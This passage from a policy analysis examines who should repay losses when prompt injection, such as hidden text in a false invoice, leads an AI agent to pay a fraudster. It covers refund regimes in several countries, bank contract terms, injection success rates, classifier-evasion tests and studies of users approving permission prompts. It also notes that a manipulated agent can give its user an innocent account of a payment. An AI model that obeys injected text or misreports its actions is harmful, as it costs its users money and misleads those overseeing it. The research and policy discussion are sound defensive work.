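Since June 2023, Zelle's rules have required banks in the network to refund some victims of imposter scams, in which a fraudster claims to represent a bank, a government agency or an existing service provider. Federal law does not require these refunds. But Zelle's operator, Early Warning, did not publish the full criteria when it introduced the rule, so victims could not easily tell whether they qualified. Because the policy is voluntary, the network could also withdraw it more easily than a legislature could repeal a legal right to a refund.

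In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Early Warning, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. It alleged that customers of the three banks had lost more than $870 million to fraud over Zelle's seven years, and that the defendants had failed to protect them. The bureau dropped the case in March 2025, under a new administration, before any court had decided whether the allegations were true, and it cannot bring the same claims again.

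New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning in August 2025. She alleges that the company launched Zelle without basic safeguards and that fraudsters stole more than $1 billion through it between 2017 and 2023. Early Warning rejects the allegations. The suit is about the network's design and the company's conduct, so a win for the state would not by itself create a general right to a refund.

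### The same invoice under five systems

Suppose a homeowner owes a builder the equivalent of £900. A fraudster intercepts the builder's invoice and changes only the account number. The homeowner sees nothing wrong with it and pays by bank transfer, ignoring any warning that the names do not match. Every firm has met its duties, and a money mule has already moved the funds on.

| System | Who pays | What could change the result |
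|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement requirement | The sending and receiving firms, less an excess of up to £100 | Gross negligence by the homeowner |
| Singapore's framework | The homeowner | A goodwill payment from the bank |
| Australia's framework, from 31 March 2027 | The regulated firms, if the automatic refund for small losses goes ahead; otherwise the homeowner | A breach by a bank, telecoms firm or platform |
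| EU regulation, once it applies | The homeowner | A failure in a payment firm's name check or other required controls |
| United States, through Zelle | Usually the homeowner | A refund under the network's rule on imposter scams |

A loss of A$9,000 would be too large for Australia's automatic refund, so the homeowner would have to show that a firm had broken a duty.

The results also depend on the fraudster's story. If the fraudster had phoned the homeowner and claimed to work for their bank, the EU rule would require a full refund, and Zelle's rule might require one too. The homeowner would still get nothing under Singapore's framework if they had made the transfer themselves. If the homeowner had instead typed a password into a fake banking site and the fraudster had sent the money, Singapore's framework could apply, but only if the bank or telecoms firm had broken a duty.

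### Duties on firms outside banking

Under the British refund rule and Zelle's voluntary one, only payment firms bear the cost. The other three systems also place duties on companies that fraudsters use to reach victims. Telecoms firms in Singapore may have to compensate phishing victims, platforms in Australia will be open to claims for damages, and platforms in the EU may have to repay payment firms.

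Singapore deals separately with online platforms, which were the first point of contact in 89% of its scam cases in early 2026. A bill introduced in August 2026 allows penalties of up to S$10 million each time an online service fails to meet its anti-scam obligations, according to AsiaOne's *New anti-scam Bill empowers authorities to fine online service providers* (2026). These penalties give platforms a reason to act but do not refund victims. Parliament passed the bill in September. The law also lets the police order banks and telecoms firms to share information and disable scam accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

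These schemes show that legislators are willing to hold a company responsible for a scam even if it never handled the money. A company that supplies an AI agent could be in that position, since it may neither hold the user's account nor process the payment. But none of the three schemes has a category for suppliers of AI agents. Australia's scheme starts with three sectors, and the government can add others. According to PwC Legal, the EU rules will cover hosting companies, phone makers and certain technical service providers as well as platforms. Some suppliers of AI agents might therefore be covered because of other services they provide.

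The EU's liability rule for platforms would suit a shopping assistant that kept recommending a fake shop after someone had reported it, as long as the law treated the assistant as a platform. It would not suit the case of the £900 invoice, because the hidden text arrives in a private email and nobody could have told the agent's supplier to remove it.

A breach-based rule for such cases would have to specify the supplier's duties. Singapore's regulators left malware scams out of their framework because protective measures were still developing and they thought it too early to define duties. They could make the same objection about prompt injection, which no developer can reliably prevent. The objection is weaker for controls outside the model, such as spending limits and fixed lists of payees, because a regulator can already describe these and check whether a supplier provides them.

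## Where a deceived person and a manipulated agent differ

The case for treating a manipulated agent like a deceived person depends on five claims:

1. A third party deceives somebody or something that has authority to pay.
2. The payment passes the sending firm's checks because its credentials are genuine.
3. Losses arrive separately, so payment firms can spread the cost of refunds.
4. Firms that bear the losses have ways to prevent them.
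5. Firms can tell honest and reasonably careful victims from the rest.

For people, British experience broadly supports these claims. Agents differ from people on every one, though some of the differences help the comparison.

### Commands and lies

An agent that believes a seller's lie and acts on it resembles Mr G, but an agent that obeys a hidden command may have no false belief.

This weakens the comparison less than it might seem, because a refund is meant to help the person who lost the money. The owner of the microbusiness loses £900 to a fraudster's dishonesty whether the invoice contained a command or a lie.

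In ordinary authorized push payment (APP) fraud, the person who could stop the payment believes the fraudster's story. When a fraudster manipulates an agent, the user may know nothing about the story and have no reason to defend it.

### One page and 10,000 agents

A scammer on the phone works on one victim at a time. A fake advert reaches thousands of people, but each of them still has to fall for it. Hidden text on a web page can reach every agent that reads the page, and the fraudster does no further work.

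Suppose 10,000 agents that can make payments read such a page, and the instruction works on 2% of them. If each of those 200 agents pays £900, the fraudster receives £180,000 from one page.

The 2% is a reasonable assumption. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Contestants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack, which a real fraudster usually cannot do.

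A total of £180,000 is not unusual for fraud against people. The greater difference is that agents may fail together. If each of the 10,000 agents had a separate 2% chance of failing, the loss would fall between about £155,000 and £205,000 in 95% of cases. The agents might instead all run on the same model with the same settings, so that an instruction works on all of them or on none. If 2% of instructions work, the average loss is still £180,000 per page, but one page in 50 takes £9 million and the rest take nothing.

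An insurer that charged £25 per agent would collect £250,000, which would almost certainly cover the separate failures but would fall £8.75 million short if a page fooled every agent. Real agents fall between these extremes, because they have different settings and the same model can respond differently to the same text.

Insurers already worry that one failure could cause many losses at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) tests AI risks against the usual conditions for insurance and finds that dependence on a few models breaks three of them: losses must be independent, the largest possible loss must have a limit, and customers must be willing to pay a premium that covers the risk. According to Tom's Hardware, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a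 thousand simultaneous losses from a failure further up the supply chain.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers. It adds that this risk is partly reduced because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. According to the report, insurers now manage the risk by excluding some losses and keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The company behind the report sells insurance for AI agents, and Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry think its warnings are overstated.

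The same attack can still work on different models, however. Dziemian's team found attack strategies that carried over to several model families and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. This result may exaggerate how easily attacks spread, because contestants could copy what had worked on one model and adapt it for another, although criminals can also copy each other.

A bank that had to refund manipulated payments would face the same problem as the insurer. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that payment firms' total exposure could be significant if regulators applied the British refund rule's approach to agents. The £85,000 cap would not help, because it limits the size of each claim, not how many there are. A bank that supplied the same agent to all its customers would be especially exposed, and might have to decide thousands of claims in the same week.

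Large attacks are also easier to notice. If 200 strangers each send £900 to one account in an afternoon, the receiving firm has a good chance of spotting it, so the fraudster needs many mule accounts. Invoice fraud is harder to repeat at this scale because each invoice should name a supplier the business uses.

Linked failures therefore make the comparison a weaker guide to financing refunds, since the British rule assumes that losses occur more or less separately. They do not weaken an individual user's claim, because a user is no more to blame when 9,999 other people's agents fail at the same time.

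### Repairing an agent

A bank can warn its customers about a scam, but some may still fall for it. An agent's supplier can test the agent before release and then correct it for every user at once.

Anthropic did something like this with the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its programming agent, in which a separate AI classifier reviews risky actions so that the user does not have to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a safety company, shared attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, including with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks targeted programming work,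 so the rates are a poor guide to payments, but the same method would apply.

A repaired agent can still fail against a different attack. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted text in records such as a friend's payment or a bill. One version was a well-known test attack, written as if it came from the user and addressed to the model by name. It had no effect on any of the models. A plain instruction from a third party, placed in the same record, did affect them. A developer who had tested only the well-known attack would have seen no failures.

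Updates can also spread a fault. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable for all users, then reversed the change a week later because many found it sycophantic. Trout and colleagues still consider rapid updates an advantage overall, because they give a shared weakness less time to cause losses.

Because an agent can be repaired, one correction can protect everybody who uses it, which strengthens the argument that liability can prevent fraud. But a bank cannot retrain another company's software, so it can only restrict or refuse the agent's payments. Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* recommends "kill switches" that firms can activate quickly when agents start to misbehave. To use one without blocking other agents, the bank has to know which agent ordered each payment.

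### Stopping a payment to ask

According to Buckingham Capital Consulting, British payment firms can delay a suspect payment for up to 72 hours, which gives them time to talk to the customer. Talking to the customer does not always stop the fraud. Barclays phoned Mrs Philipp about both of her transfers, and she confirmed them because she trusted the fraudster.

Questioning a manipulated agent would work no better than questioning a deceived person, but the agent's user has usually never spoken to the fraudster. Interrupting the agent to ask its user could therefore work better than interrupting a deceived person, as long as the user thinks before answering.

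Experiments suggest that many users will approve a dangerous action when an agent asks for permission. Anthropic reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a programming agent that kept asking for permission. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for a product that asks less often, and the testers were not protecting their own files. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with approval becoming routine.

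People also approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in normal use, but this is weaker evidence because most of the requests are probably harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it tried to do seven things nobody had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set rules for actions such as spending and deleting, and mostly chose "ask". When the agent did ask, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, including the lounge pass in 19 cases out of 31. Nobody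 had manipulated the agent, and some of them may have wanted the lounge pass, but a fraudster could also ask for something small and useful.

Users usually fail to notice when an agent has been manipulated. In an experiment with 303 people, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% spotted anything wrong after a general notice at the start. An alert that interrupted their work raised this to 25%.

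The content of the prompt also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests about email, documents and procurement, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
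| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information helped, although the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than most users do, because half of their requests were unsafe. A business owner might approve hundreds of genuine invoices before seeing a false one.

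If the user must approve every payment, approval is therefore likely to become routine. Asking only about unusual payments, such as the first one to a new account, would preserve more of the user's attention. The prompt could also include a warning that the payment is irreversible, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests for permission prompts in general. If the user reads the prompt and still approves the payment because they believe the fraudster's story, the fraudster has deceived a person, and the case is ordinary APP fraud.

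### What a fraud system loses and gains

Banks look for signs of fraud in how customers behave and where the money goes. A customer entering an account number dictated by a caller may type slowly or hesitate before confirming. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* points out that these signals exist only when a person is using a device. FICO sells fraud detection, but the point is hard to dispute. An agent connected directly to the bank sends the same kind of request whether or not somebody has fooled it.

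Other information can replace some of what the bank loses. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) describes a detector that combines spending history with facts about the agent, such as its identity and its limits. The detector caught more than 99% of the simulated payments in which one agent impersonated another or an agent exceeded its permissions, but only 72% of those from compromised agents, meaning legitimate agents that somebody had manipulated or taken over.

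That gap makes sense because a compromised agent has the right identity and may stay within its limits. The data were synthetic, so the 72% measures how well the detector recognized attacks its designer had simulated. A bank should not expect the same rate with real customers.

A manipulated agent may leave better evidence of the fraud than a deceived person can. Mr G could describe a phone call and produce an email. An agent's log might contain the whole invoice, including the hidden text, and show that the agent replaced the account number immediately after reading that text.

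Dziemian and colleagues warn that a manipulated agent may give its user an innocent explanation, and that full logs are too long for people to check in practice. This makes it hard for a user to notice the fraud, but it is less of a problem for an investigator who can search the log of a single payment. The log should come from software outside the model, since a manipulated agent's own account is unreliable. Hossain and colleagues gathered their evidence this way, recording what the agent did and ignoring what it said it had done.

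Without the human signals, a manipulated agent's payment will pass even more of the bank's checks than an ordinary APP fraud payment. This makes the comparison closer, but it also makes the bank less able to prevent the loss. Good logs help mainly with deciding who should get a refund, and only if the bank or an ombudsman can obtain them.

### How an owner could fake an attack

Suppose the owner of a microbusiness writes a false invoice with hidden instructions to pay an accomplice. The owner tests the invoice on a copy of the business's agent until it works, and the accomplice then emails it to the real one. The agent sends £900, the owner claims to be a victim, and the bank refunds at least £800. The accomplice returns most of the £900 to the owner.

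People can already fake a scam without an agent by paying a friend and inventing a story, which Frontier Economics calls first-party fraud. An agent makes the lie easier to tell. The owner does not have to invent a conversation or explain why the story was convincing, because the hidden text is real and the log records the agent obeying it. The owner also knows the agent's settings and limits, which a stranger would have to guess.

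The log proves that someone manipulated the agent, but not who wrote the instruction, and it could have been the owner. The best evidence is where the money went, since the owner profits only if some of it comes back. An investigator could also ask whether the owner raised the spending limit shortly before the payment, or whether other customers received the same text. These signs are not conclusive, because an invoice fraudster may also tailor the text to one business, and an honest owner may raise a limit to pay a large bill.

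Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require forensic reports before settling major claims. On a £900 claim, a full report could cost more than the refund. Banks would need a cheaper routine check and could keep full reports for large or repeated claims.

Hogan Lovells describes an even simpler false claim, which doesn't require anyone to plant anything. A customer asks an agent to buy something, keeps the goods and then claims the agent acted without permission. The firm may have to refund the payment as unauthorized if it has no evidence of what the customer asked for, so a signed mandate would be more useful here than a log of what the agent read.

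None of this justifies refusing all refunds for manipulated payments, just as invented scams don't justify refusing all victims of APP fraud. But when a firm asks for proof, it should rely less on the customer's story and more on the records of the agent and the receiving account.

### What counts as care

A person who pays a false invoice can be careful or careless at the moment of payment. The user of an agent makes most of the important choices earlier, when choosing the agent, setting its limits and deciding how closely to supervise it. As Ashfords puts it, the payment results from a system interpreting "a standing set of objectives". The UK's consumer standard of caution suits agent payments badly, because the main duty it places on consumers is to heed warnings about a particular payment, which an agent's user may never see.

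The user's choice of agent should usually matter little, since users cannot easily tell which models resist manipulation. But users do control the limits on the agent's payments, and a user who caps them at £1,000 and allows them only to stored suppliers has taken real precautions.

Suppose a shop owner gives an experimental agent unrestricted access to the business account, although the agent's supplier says not to use it with real money. The agent sends £900 to a mule. The bank phones the owner, explains that the agent followed hidden instructions and advises disconnecting it. The owner leaves it running, and a week later the same fraudster takes another £900. Whether the owner was careless before the first loss is arguable, but leaving the agent running was clearly careless, because the owner had a specific warning and could have prevented the second loss in a minute.

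In a borderline case, an owner uses a well-known agent, keeps the £1,000 limit and has the agent ask before it pays any new account. During a busy month the owner approves 60 genuine requests. The next request names a mule's account, and the owner approves it within two seconds.

The bank can argue that the owner had a chance to stop the payment and did not read the screen. The owner can reply that about 95% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Those testers had none of their own money at risk, so their behaviour does not prove that the owner acted reasonably. But British firms can refuse a refund only for gross negligence, and a mistake most people would make is hard to call gross. The owner should probably get the refund here, though that might change if the prompt had included a clear warning that the payment was likely to be a scam.

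An owner who had switched the prompts off would have a weaker case, though switching them off is also common. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Programmers can often restore a file from a backup, but a bank transfer is final, so users should take more care with payments. Even so, if an owner switched off the prompts but kept a low limit and a fixed list of suppliers, it would be harsh to treat them like an owner who gave the agent the whole account.

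## Who should bear the loss from a manipulated payment

If a reasonably careful owner gets the £900 back, the fraudster will rarely fund the refund. The money could instead come from the sending firm, the receiving firm, the company that supplied the agent, or a shop or platform that carried the fraudster's text.

### Finding the cheapest preventer

Most proposals put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That party will then pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the fraud. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If nobody could have prevented the loss at a sensible cost, it should fall on whoever can best absorb it, for instance by spreading it over many customers.

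Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 200 invoices that give an agent new bank details is false. For £900 invoices, the expected loss is £4.50 each. If a bookkeeper can expose the fraud with a ten-minute phone call that costs the business £3, the call is worth making. For £20,000 invoices, the expected loss is £100 each, so the same call saves far more than it costs.

The user seems able to prevent the fraud most cheaply here, but can make the call only after learning that the bank details have changed. The agent's supplier could store payees' details where the agent cannot edit them and alert the user to any change, for perhaps 50p per invoice. The alert and the call together cost £3.50, still less than £4.50, but neither prevents the fraud on its own.

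A rule that puts the whole loss on one party then works badly. If the user bears the loss, the supplier saves nothing by building the alert, although the alert might attract more customers. If the supplier bears it, the user has no financial reason to phone anyone and may just click "confirm".

Sharing the loss gives both parties a reason to prevent fraud, but a weaker one than bearing all of it would. A firm that bears half of a £4.50 expected loss saves at most £2.25 by preventing the fraud, so it will not pay for a £3 check, even though the check is worth making.

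Contracts can partly fix this. A bank that bears the loss can refuse to deal with agents that lack an alert, which gives suppliers a reason to build one even if the law doesn't require them to. But this works only if the bank knows which agents it is dealing with.

The party that can prevent a loss may be unable to pay for it. A start-up with five staff may be the only company that can fix its agent, but it could not refund 10,000 users if one malicious web page manipulated the agent into making payments. A large bank could cover those refunds but could not fix the start-up's software.

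### The case for leaving the loss with the user

One argument for making the user bear the loss is that the user chose the agent, set its limits and enjoys the time it saves. The user also knows the supplier and can phone them. Several large American banks have written this view into their contracts.

Wells Fargo may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and it reserves the right to block such tools, according to *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank's summary of terms that took effect on 24 November. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the full agreement, in which the bank regards an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" and says it does not "monitor, screen, or review" what agents do. Faisal interprets these terms as covering agents that act on manipulated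 inputs, such as a prompt injection.

The customer must also cut off an agent's access, tell the bank and keep proof of having done so. The customer remains responsible for what the agent does until the bank receives this notice.

These terms extend an older rule about human delegates. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), the version in force from May, already made customers responsible for everything a delegate did with their accounts, including transactions they "did not want or intend". But each delegate needed a separate username and password, so the bank could see who was acting and block that person. An agent that uses its user's login gives the bank no such information. The new agreement lets Wells Fargo require customers to register their agents, which would give the bank some of that information.

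Citi's new terms go further than Wells Fargo's by making the customer responsible even if somebody hacks the agent, according to a Korean news article, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). This is harder to defend, because Regulation E gives American consumers a strong claim when a thief uses stolen credentials. Wells Fargo's liability terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", so they cannot remove a refund that the law requires. They matter most where the law is unclear, and for business accounts, which Regulation E does not cover.

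JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon said on an October earnings call that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts must take responsibility for that decision, according to the Chinese news report *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (财联社, 2026). He added that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because of the risk to clients and to JPMorgan itself (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, 2026).

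Holding owners responsible for a choice is fair if they could have made a better one. An owner can choose an agent with a spending limit and a fixed list of payees, but cannot easily tell whether the agent will obey hidden text. If the owner bears the whole loss, the bank and the supplier gain little from reducing the risk that the owner cannot see.

The banks' conduct also weakens the claim that they can do nothing about agents. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026), large US banks are detecting outside agents in customers' accounts and removing them. A bank that can recognize an agent well enough to remove it could also hold that agent's first payment to a new account. This ability justifies expecting banks to take some responsibility, but not making them pay for every manipulated payment, because they probably miss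 many agents.

Banks have a commercial interest in these terms too. The Swedish article *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) points out that several banks tightened their rules on outside agents while building their own AI assistants. A customer who fears liability for an outside agent has more reason to use the bank's assistant.

### The case for making payment firms pay

Pinsent Masons expects that the UK refund rule will probably need to cover prompt injection, though Freshfields has warned about the cost to payment firms.

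The argument for bearing part of the loss is strongest for the receiving firm. It opened the mule's account, and only it can close the account or freeze the money inside. A receiving firm that now pays half of the refund when a fraudster deceives a person has no obvious reason to pay less when the fraudster manipulates that person's AI agent.

The sending firm has a better defence, since it neither built nor chose the agent. But it is the last party to handle the payment before the money leaves. It knows whether the account is new and whether the name matches, and it can hold the payment until the user confirms. It can also spread losses over millions of customers, as long as the losses do not all occur at once.

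A sending firm that had to refund manipulated payments might respond by banning outside agents. Many American institutions already restrict them. According to 财联社, the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks unauthorized agents that try to log in as customers and plans a controlled connection that would let outside models read balances but not transfer money. Citi does not let outside agents log in at all. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, wants a person to take part in authorizing any payment.

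Banning agents would stop the £900 fraud, but it would also stop every useful payment they make. A bank could restrict them instead. Hong describes how the German company Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Users had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. A bank could similarly let agents pay only stored suppliers, which would be enough for most routine invoices.

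These restrictions do not show how banks respond to liability, because American banks imposed them while telling customers that the customers would bear the loss. The banks may doubt that courts will enforce their terms, or they may have other worries, such as data security and losing business to technology companies.

### The case for making the agent's supplier pay

A New York enforcement attorney argued at a conference of The Clearing House, a payments company, that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument before a House committee in September. According to 财联社, he opposed giving AI laboratories immunity from liability and said that holding developers responsible for their products was the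 best way to keep those products safe.

The supplier can repair an agent for every user at once and chooses its default settings. If the supplier leaves the list of permitted payees empty, most users probably will too. The supplier can also tell banks when an agent is acting. Hong reports that Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a standard called "Poppy", under which a personal agent would identify itself to the businesses it deals with. A bank with this information could apply special checks to agents without guessing which customers were using them.

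"The supplier" may be several companies, though. The owner of the microbusiness might use an invoicing app from one company that runs on a language model from another. Developers can train models to resist hidden instructions, but not reliably. The app company can use ordinary software to store account numbers outside the model's reach. By the cheapest-preventer test, the app company should therefore be the first to bear the loss in a case like the £900 invoice. If the user has installed free software on their own computer, there may be no company to reimburse them.

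The New York attorney's principle also doesn't cover some manipulated payments. An agent that exceeds a £1,000 limit has broken its instructions. But if the owner told the agent to pay invoices using whatever bank details were on them, the agent's supplier can say that it did what the owner asked. A rule about exceeding instructions would then give suppliers a reason to write vague instructions. A better test would be whether the supplier had provided controls that could have stopped the payment.

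Suppliers would pass the cost on to their users. If they charged more for agents that could pay anyone than for agents restricted to stored payees, users could learn something from the price difference about the risk that they cannot discover for themselves.

### Platforms, shops and card chargebacks

A marketplace that displays a fraudster's listing can search it for hidden text and take it down, which protects every later visitor, human or software. The case for making the marketplace pay is good if somebody had already reported the listing, and weaker if nobody had, because a false claim about stock looks like any other product notice. The case is weaker still against an innocent shop if a fraudster planted instructions in its customer reviews. Only an email service carried the £900 invoice, and few people would want it to read every private invoice for signs of dishonesty.

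Chargebacks can already shift losses on card payments to the seller's side. A cardholder who never received the goods asks the card issuer to reverse the payment. The issuer claims the money from the merchant's bank through the card network, and that bank takes it from the merchant. If the merchant has vanished, its bank normally bears the loss. The bank therefore has good reason to investigate merchants before accepting them, just as the UK refund rule gives receiving firms a reason to look for mules.

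If an agent uses a card to buy walking boots from a fake shop and the boots do not arrive, its user can ask for a chargeback on that ground alone, without proving that anyone manipulated the agent. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes a credit card issuer jointly liable with the seller for an item that costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000, so it would cover boots at £140.

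Chargebacks help less when the goods arrive. Suppose a seller's lie led the agent to buy a more expensive camera than the user wanted. The seller delivered what the agent ordered, so the user would have to show that the purchase was unauthorized or that the seller had misdescribed the product. PYMNTS notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. The bank may also see what the agent spent but not what the user had asked for, which a signed mandate would help establish.

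The £900 went by bank transfer, which has no chargeback. Paying suppliers by card would give the owner more protection, and a fraudster would need a merchant account instead of a mule's account. But suppliers pay fees on card sales, and many would not accept a card for a £20,000 invoice.

### Four ways to divide £900 and £20,000

Suppose the microbusiness loses £900 to a false invoice, and a building firm with 40 staff loses £20,000 to one that seems to come from its timber merchant. In both cases hidden text deceived the agent, and nobody recovers the money. The table shows the result of each allocation as if it covered both businesses, although the building firm is too large for the UK refund rule. Where payment firms refund the user automatically, they deduct a £100 excess, as the present rule allows.

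| Allocation | User | Sending firm | Receiving firm | Agent's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | £900 or £20,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Equal split between payment firms | £100 | £400 or £9,950 | £400 or £9,950 | £0 |
| Three-way split | £100 | £267 or £6,633 | £267 or £6,633 | £267 or £6,633 |
| Breached duty: only the supplier at fault | £0 | £0 | £0 | £900 or £20,000 |
| Breached duty: nobody at fault | £900 or £20,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

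If the user bears the loss, the expected loss on each invoice with new bank details is £4.50 for the microbusiness owner and £100 for the building firm. Both have a reason to make the £3 phone call, if the agent tells them that the details have changed. The payment firms and the supplier save nothing by helping, unless customers would otherwise leave for a competitor with better controls. This allocation suits the building firm better than the microbusiness, because a company that pays £20,000 invoices can usually afford a finance department with a procedure for checking them.

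Under an equal split, the sending firm's expected loss is £2 on a £900 invoice and £49.75 on a £20,000 one. It would pay £3 for a staff check on the larger payment but rely on an automatic hold costing a few pence for the smaller one. The receiving firm has the same expected losses and can reduce them by closing mule accounts. The agent's supplier pays nothing, so any pressure on it has to come from banks that refuse to accept its agents.

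With a £100 excess, the building firm's expected loss is 50p per invoice, whether the invoice is for £900 or £20,000. It therefore has no financial reason to make a £3 call, even though the call would prevent an expected loss of £100 on the larger invoice. One solution is to refund users who received a clear alert only if they made the call. Another is to set the excess as a share of the payment. An excess of more than 3%, or £600 on a £20,000 invoice, would make the call worthwhile. On a £900 invoice, the excess would have to exceed two-thirds of the payment, which would defeat the purpose of the refund, so small payments need cheaper safeguards than a phone call.

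In a three-way split, the supplier's expected loss on a £900 invoice is £1.33. Although this is less than a third of the total, it exceeds the 50p cost of the alert, so the supplier would build the alert if it prevented most of the fraud. But the split cuts the payment firms' shares by a third. A receiving firm would save £267 instead of £400 by stopping a mule, so it would have less reason to do so, even though the supplier can do nothing about mules.

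Collecting the supplier's share could also be difficult. The sending firm would presumably refund the victim, then have to find the supplier and claim a third of the refund. If the supplier is abroad or insolvent, the payment firms would either cover its share or refund the victim only in part.

Under the last allocation, a party pays only if it breached a specific duty. Suppose the law requires suppliers to keep payees' details out of the agent's reach and requires sending firms to hold an agent's payment after a name mismatch. A supplier that ignored its duty would pay the full £900 or £20,000, so it would have a strong reason to spend 50p on the alert but no reason to do more. If everyone complied and a fraudster still succeeded, perhaps by opening an account in the supplier's name, the user would bear the loss.

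Someone must also establish what happened, which is worth the expense for a £20,000 loss but often not for a £900 one. This favours refunding small losses automatically and investigating fault for large ones, as Australia has proposed for scams generally. Automatic refunds also suit small payments because the users who make them can do little to prevent the loss at a reasonable cost. The building firm can do much more, and it has more at stake in the result of an inquiry.

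### Whether suppliers would respond as payment firms did

In the UK, the payment firms with the worst records improved most after they became liable for refunds, probably in part because they had not yet made some cheap improvements. Suppliers of AI agents may also have cheap improvements left to make. Google's sample shopping agent for AP2 left its payment limits empty, and filling them in requires no advance in AI. Liability could plausibly lead suppliers to make such improvements quickly.

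Payment firms were also unusually well prepared to respond. They had fraud teams, years of data and supervisors who could insist on changes, and few could stop sending and receiving payments. Most suppliers of agents are outside payment regulation. A supplier may never learn that a payment was fraudulent, because the user complains to the bank. A supplier billed for part of each refund would at least learn how often its agents had failed.

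A supplier could also respond in ways that do not prevent fraud, such as removing the payment feature, moving the risk to users through its contract, or making the agent ask for approval before every payment. If a user's approval were a complete defence, the supplier would benefit from asking for approval as often as possible, even though people tend to approve requests without much thought after the first few dozen. Liability would therefore have to depend partly on what the approval screen showed and how often it appeared.

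Small suppliers pose a different problem because they cannot lose more than they have. In the earlier example, there is a 2% chance that 10,000 agents fail together and lose £9 million. A supplier with only £1 million has an expected loss of £20,000 instead of £180,000, so it would have little reason to spend more than £20,000 on prevention, even if £100,000 would remove the risk. Compulsory insurance would help because the insurer would charge for a £9 million risk and could demand better controls, but the premium might put some small suppliers out of business.

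British payment firms already had effective tools for delaying suspicious payments and monitoring incoming money. For suppliers, the closest equivalents are spending limits, stored payees and alerts, all enforced outside the model. The UK evidence is a reasonable guide to whether liability would make suppliers adopt these safeguards, but not to whether it would lead developers to build models that fraudsters cannot manipulate, because nobody knows how to build such models.

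### What governments are considering

In *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, HM Treasury asks how payment regulation should adapt to agents (Question 15). Its examples are the rules on authentication, consent, and liability for unauthorized payments. They do not include refunds for authorized payments, which the Payment Systems Regulator controls separately. Changing only the listed rules might not help an owner who had let the agent choose the account, because the bank would say that the payment was authorized.

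The chapter on agents describes them mainly as an opportunity for British business and does not propose who should bear the losses they cause. Elsewhere in the paper, the government says it intends to revoke the present rules on strong customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write more flexible ones. The new rules will affect how an agent proves that it has its user's permission. The paper also mentions possible changes to the definition of a payment initiation service. A wider definition could bring some suppliers of agents under payment regulation, where the FCA could supervise them.

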